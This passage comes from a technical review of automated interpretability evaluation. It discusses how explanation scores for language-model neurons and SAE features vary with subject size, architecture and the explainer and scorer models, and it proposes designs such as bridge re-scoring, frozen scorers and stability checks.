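| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

Surprisal measures how much an explanation helps a language model predict the words of activating passages compared with others.

Given these correlations, fuzzing, simulation and detection scores are unlikely to reflect only clues in the items. But the correlations are too imprecise to rank the three methods. With 81 explanations, the 95 per cent interval for fuzzing runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.79. The ratings may also miss the errors that Huang and colleagues found. If the raters saw only passages that activate the feature, as the top of the scale suggests, they could give full marks to an explanation that also fits a lot of other text.

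Paulo and colleagues don't compare the correlations for scorers of different strength. Claude gives higher simulation scores than Llama 70B, but we don't know whether its scores also agree better with human ratings.

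## Comparisons across subject model sizes

In 2023, Bills and colleagues found that scores fell sharply as the subject model grew. Atkinson and Feucht write that scores "plummet" with a larger subject but rise only slowly with a larger explainer. Bills and colleagues changed one of the three models at a time, so a change of explainer or simulator can't have caused the fall. These models could still have contributed to it, because a fixed explainer or simulator may work less well for some subjects than for others.

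OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain, and scores did decline with depth. But this decline lowers a larger model's average only if scores depend on how many layers come before a layer, rather than on its relative position in the model. In a hypothetical case where the first layer scores 0.30 and each further layer scores 0.005 less, a 12-layer subject averages 0.27 and a 48-layer subject averages 0.18. If scores instead fall evenly from 0.30 in the first layer to 0.10 in the last, both subjects average 0.20. Layer-by-layer scores for subjects of several sizes would show which pattern holds.

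SAE features don't show the same decline. Paulo and colleagues found that scores in Gemma 2 9B were lowest in the earliest layers and roughly constant after the first few. Later layers may therefore be hard to explain when the units are neurons, but they aren't hard to explain in general.

### Why larger subjects might score lower

The neurons of larger models may really be harder to explain. Some evidence for this comes from a method that needs no explainer or scorer. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran the same 10 million or so tokens through pairs of separately trained language models and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They call two neurons a match if each is the other's closest counterpart. The number of matched neurons followed a power law,

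$$|R| = c\,x^{\alpha},$$

where $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, larger models have more matched neurons but a smaller share of them. The study covered models with about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a fiftyfold range. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the number of matched neurons would grow about tenfold over that range, while their share would fall to about a fifth of what it was.

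Dravid and colleagues also report that matched neurons respond more selectively as models grow, while the rest remain less selective. If matched neurons are the ones that are easy to describe, the average score could fall even as the number of well-explained neurons rises. Suppose that easy neurons score 0.60 and all others 0.10, and that 10 per cent of the smallest model's neurons are easy. Its average is 0.15. In the largest model, with $\alpha = 0.6$, the number of easy neurons would rise from 4,000 to about 42,000, but they would make up only 2.1 per cent of the total and the average would be 0.11. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that matched neurons are easy to describe, since two models could share a neuron that nobody can describe.

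A second possibility is that the gap in capability between the evaluators and the subject narrowed. Larger models may learn more specialised concepts, which GPT-4 might miss in the excerpts or misapply when simulating. However, the gap was very large to begin with. Atkinson and Feucht give an unofficial figure of about 1.75 trillion parameters for GPT-4, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2 XL. A subject ten times the size of GPT-2 XL would still be over a hundred times smaller than GPT-4. The explainer also works from only one neuron's excerpts at a time, so a larger model's additional neurons don't necessarily mean that each one needs a more capable explainer.

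Li and colleagues found that models explained themselves better than other models did, even more capable ones. This is only weak evidence about GPT-4's lead, because their explainers received directions from inside the subject model as input instead of text.

A direct test would score each subject's neurons twice, once with a weak explainer and simulator and once with a strong pair. If the evaluators' lead over the subject matters, the strong pair should raise scores more for larger subjects. Bills and colleagues tried explainers and simulators of several sizes, but they changed only one model at a time, so their results can't show whether better evaluators help more with larger subjects.

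The third possibility is that short explanations fit larger models' neurons less well. OpenAI named this as a limitation of the method, because a neuron may respond to many distinct things or to a single concept that people have no word for. A list could explain only the first kind of neuron, so letting the explainer write more would help show whether a low score comes from the short format or from a neuron that nobody can explain. If the format is the problem, longer explanations should raise scores most for the largest subject models.

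One result from Bills and colleagues supports this third reading. They searched for directions that were easy to explain by starting from a random direction, having it explained and simulated, adjusting it to raise the score, and repeating. In layer 10, the directions they found averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. So the layer contained directions the method could explain, despite its neurons' low scores. However, the search optimised the same score used to evaluate the directions, which favours directions that suit the simulator. The result also covers only one layer, not a range of model sizes.

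Scores for SAE features rose with subject model size in the Pythia models that Heap and colleagues tested, both trained and randomised. The fall in scores that Bills and colleagues found for neurons in larger models is therefore not a general rule, though the rise for SAE features doesn't show that larger models are easier to understand.

Architecture can matter more than size. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that keeps only its most strongly active neurons on, and compares it with ordinary (dense) models. GPT-4o mini explained 100 neurons from each model, then predicted whether each neuron would be active or inactive on each of 20 new passages.

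| Model | Relative width | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 0.565 |
| Dense | 4 | 0.605 |
| Dense | 32 | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 32 | 0.866 |

Here the wider dense models score higher, the opposite of what Bills and colleagues found for larger subjects. The 95 per cent interval for the narrowest model's score is 0.51 to 0.61, so the increase from width 1 to width 4 could be due to chance, but the increase from width 1 to width 32 probably isn't. Making the model sparse adds another 0.20 at the same width. OpenAI also reported that training subjects with different activation functions raised their scores. Comparing two subjects that differ in both size and architecture therefore can't isolate the effect of size, even with the same evaluators.

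### People as the evaluators

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used human participants instead of language models to study image models. It tested nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. Thirty people judged each of the 767 units.

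Participants chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time when the example images were natural photographs, and neither model size nor dataset size made a clear difference. They did slightly worse with the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, than with the oldest, GoogLeNet. Layer depth had little effect in most of the models, but in the two trained on the large dataset, later layers seemed easier to interpret and earlier ones harder, a pattern that averaging over layers hides.

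Zimmermann and colleagues had no evaluator lead to lose, because their participants came from the same pool of online workers for every model. Their result is therefore some evidence against a general rule that units become less interpretable as models grow. There are several reasons why it doesn't carry over to language models:

- The largest vision model had 89 million parameters, only a little more than the smallest Pythia model, and a seventeenth as many as GPT-2 XL.
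- Participants worked from example images and not from a written explanation, so the limits of short explanations couldn't lower their scores.
- The models differed in architecture as well as size.
- The test was easy. The two new images were the most and least activating in the whole dataset, and accuracy dropped steeply when the team chose less extreme ones. They tried the harder versions on only two models, which had the same basic design and differed in training, so an effect of model size could still appear on harder items.

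Cost also limits how many units this approach can test. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, and GPT-2 XL has more than 40 times as many neurons.

### Two subjects under the same evaluators

Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The two subjects are too close in size to show an effect of scale, but the results show how much a comparison between subjects depends on the unit being explained. The scores are medians. The team counted only the 32 or 256 most active neurons at each token, which made the neurons sparser and raised their scores.

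| Unit | Gemma fuzzing | Llama fuzzing | Gemma detection | Llama detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Neurons, top 32 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Neurons, top 256 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Llama's SAE features are easier to explain than Gemma's, but its neurons are harder. The evaluators, instructions and scoring text are the same in every row, so none of them alone can explain the reversal. The SAEs are a likely cause. The Gemma SAE has 131,000 features and the Llama one has 262,000, according to the paper's results (another passage gives 65,000). On Gemma, the larger of two SAEs scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing and 0.04 higher on detection. The team also trained the Llama SAEs on the dataset that supplied the scoring passages. This probably explains only a little of the gap, since scoring Gemma's features on text closer to their training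 data raised detection by 0.02.

For both subject models, SAE features score 0.14 to 0.30 higher than neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a smaller difference. Its Gemma SAEs had about 100 active features per token, compared with 30 to 66 in the larger Gemma SAEs that Paulo and colleagues used. This could explain some of the disagreement if features in less sparse SAEs are harder to describe.

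### Scores from different studies

Published averages for different subject models usually also come from different evaluators. The table gives medians for Paulo and colleagues and means for the rest. The value for Bills and colleagues is the one that Choi and colleagues quote.

| Study | Subject | Unit | Explainer | Scorer | Score type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Simulation | 0.151 |
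| Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Neurons | Fine-tuned Llama 8B | Fine-tuned Llama 8B | Simulation | 0.61 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | SAE features | Fine-tuned copy of the subject | Fine-tuned simulator | Simulation | 0.451 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | SAE features | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Fuzzing | 0.76 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | SAE features | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Fuzzing | 0.81 |
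| *Sparse Transformer* | Dense model, width 32 | Neurons | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | Detection | 0.667 |

The first two rows use the same unit and type of score. The second subject model is about five times larger than the first, and its average score is four times higher. The evaluators and the way of choosing descriptions also changed, so this does not necessarily contradict Bills and colleagues' finding that scores fall as subject models grow.

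The second and third rows have almost the same subject, but the third row covers SAE features instead of neurons and uses different evaluators. The average drops from 0.61 to 0.451. This may have more to do with the explainers than with the switch to features, since Li and colleagues' explainers never saw any text that activated the feature. When Paulo and colleagues kept the evaluators fixed, they found that features were easier to explain than neurons in the same family of models.

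Scores from three early projects also can't show a trend with subject size, because the unit being explained changed along with the subject model. After earlier work on neurons in GPT-2 XL, Cunningham and colleagues studied SAE features in a Pythia model about a twentieth of its size. In 2024, Anthropic applied a similar approach to SAE features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model. Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing scores can't be added to the comparison, because they are on a different scale from simulation scores.

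Recent releases for larger models offer better material for a comparison, but they don't include explanation scores. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, published in January 2025 by the interpretability company Goodfire, covers one layer of each model, about 60 per cent of the way through. It reports sparsity, fidelity and how well the features steer the model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rating the steered answers from 0 to 10.

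Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, covers a wider range of subject sizes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used it to study published explanations for subjects with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, with 16,384 features in every SAE. Keeping that number fixed avoids the problem in Heap and colleagues' study, where the SAEs grew with the subject. But a larger model probably represents more concepts, and fitting them into the same number of features could make each feature broader and harder to describe.

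### The Neuronpedia refresh

Upgrading an explainer can also mix evaluators within a single dataset. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for some layers of 27B. Neuronpedia hosts explanations of their features, which it calls labels. In late 2025, it replaced many of these labels and added pages for three layers of the 27B model.

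| Subject | Features per SAE | Layers with new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 and 65,000 | 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,000 and 131,000 | 24, 26, 28, 30, 32 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 16,000 and 131,000 | 9, 20, 31 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 131,000 | 10, 22, 34 |

The refreshed SAEs for the two smaller sizes have about 1.6 million features in total. Neuronpedia wrote the new labels with an explainer that it had designed and tested with "thinking models" such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reason at length before they answer. Its announcement doesn't identify which models wrote the old labels or mention any rescoring. Llama 3.1 70B probably wrote some of the old labels, because Paulo and colleagues had released their explanations for both widths of the 9B SAEs in collaboration with Neuronpedia.

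If nobody scored the new labels, any scores from before the refresh apply to old labels that are no longer on the page. A researcher who quoted an old score beside a new label would be attributing one explainer's result to another. Scoring the new labels with the original scorer would fix this, and would also measure how much the new explainer had improved on the old one.

The refresh also affects comparisons within one subject model. The new labels for Gemma 2 2B start at layer 16, so different explainers may have labeled layers 8 and 20. A higher score for layer 20 could then be due to its depth or to the newer explainer.

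The refresh could help with comparisons across sizes because layer 32 of the 9B model and layer 34 of the 27B model both have labels from the new explainer. Both layers are about three-quarters of the way through their models, and each has an SAE with 131,000 features. If layer 34 were compared with an unrefreshed layer of the 9B model, the two sets of labels would come from different explainers.

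### When an upgrade invalidates a comparison

The choice of explaining and scoring models most clearly undermines comparisons of raw averages from different studies. We can't use the average simulation scores for GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to determine which model's neurons are easier to explain, since a change of simulator alone can account for half of the gap.

A ranking within one study remains valid after newer evaluators appear, but only as a result about the evaluators that produced it. Scores fell for larger subjects when GPT-4 did the explaining and scoring, and only a rerun would show whether they also fall with GPT-4's successors. Large gaps between subjects are more likely than small ones to keep their direction when the evaluators change. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Qwen kept its lead over Llama as a subject when the explainer changed, but the size of the lead varied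 by almost 17 points, so a lead of two or three points might well have reversed.

Some score differences between studies are too large to come only from the choice of explainer and scorer. Suppose one team scores neurons in Llama 3.1 8B using Llama 70B as explainer and scorer, and another scores SAE features in the same model using Llama 8B in both roles. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, switching from the 70B to the 8B model in either role lowered the fuzzing score by 0.06, although one of those figures may be a copying error. If the two effects add up and apply to this subject model, the features' score would drop from 0.81 to about 0.69, still well above the neurons' 0.55.

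This reasoning holds only if the evaluator effect was measured on the same type of score, with test items built in the same way. In simulation, a gap of 0.14 would be smaller than the effect of replacing one simulator. In detection, EleutherAI's harder inactive passages lowered scores by more than any swap of evaluators has. Even a gap larger than the evaluator effect may not come from the subject model's size, as in the example, where it comes from the unit.

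Claims about what current tools can explain can become outdated as the tools improve. OpenAI's statement that its technique worked poorly for larger models described the tools of 2023, so it doesn't establish that the explainers of 2026 can't explain larger models well. Researchers need new scores as well as better explainers to update such a claim. Neuronpedia's refresh published newer explanations, but without new scores, researchers can't tell how much more of Gemma 2 those explanations capture.

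## Study designs that separate the effects

The most direct way to compare an early study with a later one is to run a sample of the early study's features through the later study's explainer and scorer. This procedure, called bridge re-scoring, measures how much the new explainer and scorer change the scores of the same features.

Suppose an early study gave a small subject model a mean score of 0.70, and a later study with new evaluators gave a large subject model 0.74. The table adds the two combinations neither study ran. All the numbers are invented.

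| | Small subject | Large subject | Large minus small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old evaluators | 0.70 (published) | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| New evaluators | 0.79 | 0.74 (published) | −0.05 |

The large subject leads by 0.04 in the published scores. Re-scoring the small subject with the new evaluators raises its score by 0.09 to 0.79, so the large subject trails by 0.05 when the same evaluators score both.

A team that stopped at three scores would report −0.05 as the effect of size. The fourth score shows that this figure depends on the evaluators, because the gap is −0.10 under the old pair. The new pair raises the small subject's score by 0.09 and the large subject's by 0.14. The team needs the fourth score to find this difference, because measuring the large subject's increase takes both of its scores. To find out whether evaluators work differently on different subjects, researchers need to score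 every subject with every pair of evaluators, which is called a crossed design.

The gap would normally change somewhat even if each scorer were equally accurate on both subjects. If the scores are balanced accuracies and only the scorer has changed, every score's distance from 0.5 grows by the same factor. The small subject's score rises from 0.70 to 0.79, so its distance from 0.5 grows by a factor of 1.45. The same factor would raise the large subject's score from 0.60 to 0.645 and widen the gap from 0.10 to 0.145. In the example the gap narrows, so a uniformly better scorer can't fully explain the change. Either the old scorer was especially bad at reading the large subject's explanations, or the old explainer was especially bad at writing them.

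Separating the explainer's effect from the scorer's requires testing each explainer with each scorer, which gives eight scores instead of four. The easiest one to add is the new scorer's score on the old explanations, because it requires no new explanations. If that score were 0.72 for the large subject model, the new scorer would account for 0.12 of the model's gain from 0.60 to 0.74, and the new explainer would account for the other 0.02.

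The passages should stay the same throughout, because van der Ben and colleagues found that a new random sample of examples can change individual features' scores. If the two studies built their test items differently, the old features also need to be scored on items built the new way.

Money is rarely the obstacle to these studies. At the prices Paulo and colleagues gave, running detection on 400 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $22, although token-by-token simulation would cost nearly $900. Choosing enough features for a precise comparison takes more planning. If feature scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, close to the spread in Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing results, 100 features per subject give a 95 per cent margin of about 0.04 on the gap between two subjects, barely enough to detect a gap of 0.05. With 400 features per subject, the margin falls to 0.02.

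Exam boards face a similar problem when they replace one version of a test with another. If the average mark rises, the new students may be better or the new version may be easier. The standard remedy is test equating, in which one group of students takes both versions, or both versions share some questions, and the board uses the results to convert scores between the versions. In bridge re-scoring, the features are the students and the pairs of evaluators are the versions of the test.

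Equating works only if the same conversion holds for every group of students, and in the example it does not hold for both subject models. A conversion based on the small subject model would subtract 0.09 from the large one's 0.74, giving an estimated score of 0.65 under the old evaluators, but the actual score is 0.60. For the same reason, EleutherAI's proposed calibration curve between scorers would need to be tested on each new subject model.

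### A frozen scorer as a common reference

A crossed design needs both old and new evaluators, but the old ones may no longer be usable, as Lee and colleagues found with GPT-4. If a company withdraws a closed model entirely, outsiders can't rerun any score that depended on it.

Researchers also replace models that still work. When Oikarinen and colleagues compared methods for describing neurons in image models, they replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with Llama 3.1 8B in one method to save money. In another, MAIA, they replaced an early version of GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which was cheaper and performed better.

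An open-weight model avoids the problem of access because anyone can download and keep its weights. Researchers could agree on one as a permanent scorer and report its results alongside those from any newer scorer they prefer. Llama 3.1 70B is an obvious candidate. Paulo et al. and Heap et al. both scored with it, and Chen found 500 of its fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for a single SAE.

The prompt, the code and the test items would also have to stay the same. Chen recomputed Neuronpedia's fuzzing scores from the stored verdicts and got a different score from the one displayed for 112 of 1,001 runs. The averages were close, at 0.838 and 0.845, but a difference like this could matter when measuring a shift of one or two points.

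Freezing an open explainer may be harder. MAIA's explainer runs experiments on a neuron by writing code and editing images. Oikarinen and colleagues tried three open models in this role and found them all unsuitable because the models failed to produce code that ran, lost track of the images in long prompts and accepted only one image at a time. Newer open models may do better, but a frozen explainer would be no more capable than the models available when researchers chose it.

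A frozen scorer has the same weakness. If it more often misreads the explanations of larger subjects, which are more specialised, those subjects will look less interpretable than they are. The highest score it can give also falls from 0.90 to 0.75 if its accuracy $J$ drops from 0.80 for a small subject to 0.50 for a much larger one.

To detect this, researchers could have a stronger scorer read a sample of explanations from every subject. If its lead over the frozen scorer grows with subject size by more than a constant ratio of $J$ values would produce, the frozen scorer is no longer a fair reference. Researchers could then choose a successor and run both on the same features for a while. Each replacement adds error, though. If each adds an independent margin of error of 0.02, three replacements together add a margin of about 0.035.

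### Stability checks and reporting

Researchers can use bridge re-scoring and frozen scorers only if they know how earlier scores were produced. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check to run before interpreting scores and a list of details to publish with the scores.

For the check, a team picks one factor, such as the explainer or the random draw of examples, and repeats the evaluation several times while varying only that factor. It then computes two measures. The first is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

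$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

If the variance between features is 0.010 and the variance between repeated scores of the same feature is 0.006, the ICC is about 0.63, which passes the check's minimum of 0.5. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, which covered two subject models, detection passed when the explainer changed, with ICCs of 0.75 and 0.85, but failed when the random draw changed, with ICCs of 0.18 and 0.07.

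The second measure takes the $k$ highest-scoring features from each of two runs and divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. The result must be at least twice the value expected by chance.

This second threshold is easy to meet when the lists are short. With 250 features and a top ten, the expected overlap score of two random lists is about 0.02. Two lists that share a single feature score 1/19, or 0.053, about two and a half times chance. Random lists share at least one feature about a third of the time, so two runs with no real agreement could pass by luck. Averaging over many pairs of runs makes this less likely.

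The larger limitation for comparing subjects is that both measures only measure repeatability within a set of features. If a scorer consistently misreads the large subject's explanations, that subject's scores will be stable but too low. The ICC also depends on how much the features differ, so a subject whose features are about equally easy to explain can fail with the same measurement error as a subject that passes. Van der Ben and colleagues call passing both tests a minimum condition for reliable comparison, not a guarantee of validity.

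Their reporting checklist has five entries:

- the text corpus, with its size and the kind of text in it
- the number of activating examples and how the team selected them
- the number of independent random draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The checklist has no entry for the scorer because it covers only what the experiments varied, and they never varied the scorer, which the paper lists among its limitations. Two studies could therefore have identical checklists but different scores because they used different scorers. In Choi and colleagues' simulation scores, the effect of the scorer exceeded 0.2. Adding the scorer's name, version and prompt to the checklist would take no extra work. Publishing the explanations, the test items and the scorer's individual verdicts would take more storage, but it would let later researchers re-score the explanations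 themselves.

Chen instead proposes reporting each score with the best score that any rule that ignores the explanation, such as one that only counts the marks, achieves on the same items. Researchers should choose the set of rules in advance, since a rule picked after seeing the data will look better than it is. Under this proposal, a score counts as evidence about the explanation only if it is higher than the best rule's score and falls to that level or below when the scorer receives another feature's explanation.

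Suppose one study reports a fuzzing score of 0.84 where the best rule scores 0.98, and another reports 0.80 where the best rule scores 0.55. The second fuzzing score is lower, but it is better evidence that the explanations work. Subtracting the rule's score from the scorer's wouldn't put the two studies on a common scale, because a scorer may not use a clue that a rule could, as often happened with Neuronpedia's scorers. The rules take almost no compute, but they cover only the clues that somebody has thought of. The control with swapped explanations roughly doubles the cost of scoring.

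### Scoring features without explanations

A study can also remove one of the language models from the measurement. The intruder test by Paulo and Belrose, described earlier, removes the explainer by asking an evaluator to find the odd passage among five. Each passage is 32 tokens long. Four activate the feature and come from the same tenth of its activation range, with the active tokens marked. The fifth, the intruder, activates a different feature and has random tokens marked, about as many as the others have on average.

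The two authors did the human version of the test themselves, on SAE features from SmolLM2, a model with only 135 million parameters. In the 2026 conference version, which covers 105 features, they picked the intruder 64 per cent of the time overall, and 78 per cent when the examples came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80 per cent, and about one in seven scored below 30 per cent.

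An earlier version of the paper compared five language models with the human results on 56 features.

| Evaluator | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |

All but the smallest of these evaluator models rank the features much as people do. Paulo and Belrose found closer agreement with people than earlier evaluation methods had shown, though they note that people and models didn't do exactly the same task in the earlier work. Claude mostly gave lower scores than people did, so replacing people with Claude would lower a subject model's average score. The agreement also comes from features of one very small model, so it doesn't show that Claude would do as well as people, or that people could still understand the features, if the subject model were a hundred times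 larger.

To reduce the compute needed, Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the language model with a small encoder of 22 million parameters. Their method works like the embedding score but compares a new passage with other passages instead of an explanation. It had a correlation of only 0.48 with human accuracy on the intruder test, probably in part because the encoder doesn't understand the marks. For the conference version, Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned a larger encoder on passages from about 300 features that had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. This version therefore still depends on an explainer and a scorer, because they determined which features the encoder learned from.

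The intruder test uses no explanations, so it can't be used to check whether a description is accurate or which explainer is better. Paulo and Belrose accept this because they don't think a feature has to be expressible in words to be interpretable. Researchers who want to know how well a model can be described in words would need a different test. The single-word features that Heap and colleagues found in random models are also likely to score high on the intruder test, since the fifth passage is easy to spot when the other four share the same marked word.

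### Crowd workers as scorers

Human raters can replace the scoring model while the explanations stay the same. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) show crowd workers 15 images and an explanation of a neuron in an image model, and ask them to select the images that contain the described concept. The score is the correlation between the workers' labels and the neuron's activations. Earlier crowdsourced studies showed only the images that activate a neuron most, but this one estimates the correlation over the whole dataset.

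Labelling every image would cost around $600 per explanation, according to an earlier version of the paper. A small random sample would be cheap but might not contain the concept. The team therefore uses SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate where the concept appears, and samples more often from the images likely to affect the correlation most. The team then corrects for the uneven sampling by giving these images less weight, so an image with 50 times the usual chance of selection counts for one-fiftieth as much.

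The second technique accounts for the workers' error rate of about 13 per cent by using Bayes' rule to combine their answers with a prior probability that the concept is present. If two workers both say yes and the prior is 1 per cent for every image, the probability that the concept is present rises only to 31 per cent. If SigLIP had set the prior for that image at 50 per cent, the probability would rise to 98 per cent.

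Oikarinen and colleagues report that the sampling method needs about 13 times fewer images for the same accuracy and the Bayesian method needs about 3 times fewer ratings, which together cut the cost about 40-fold. They used the savings to compare several methods for explaining neurons. Even the best method had an average correlation of only about 0.2, and explainers based on large language models did no better than simpler methods.

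The scores still depend on a model because the procedure uses SigLIP. In the earlier version of the paper, Oikarinen and colleagues combined the ratings once with the same prior for every image and once with SigLIP's priors, which shows how much the scores depend on it. The table gives the average correlations for 100 neurons from each of two subject models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16.

| Explanation method | ResNet, same prior | ViT, same prior | ResNet, SigLIP prior | ViT, SigLIP prior |
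|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

ResNet's neurons score higher than ViT's under all five methods when every image has the same prior, but ViT's score higher under three of the five with SigLIP's prior. Most of the gaps that change sign are small enough to be due to chance, but the change of prior causes the reversals, since the neurons and the workers' answers are the same. Linear Explanations, which gains the most from SigLIP's prior on ViT, also used SigLIP to produce its explanations. It still comes first under both priors, so the choice of best method depends less on the prior than the ranking of the two subject models does.

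Crowd workers aren't experts, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that the results may favour simple descriptions over ones that take specialist knowledge to apply. For language models, this could lower the scores of larger subject models, as a weak scorer would. Text would probably also be slower to rate than images, because a worker can check 15 images at a glance but has to read 15 passages. Crowdsourced simulation would be slower still, since workers would have to judge every token.
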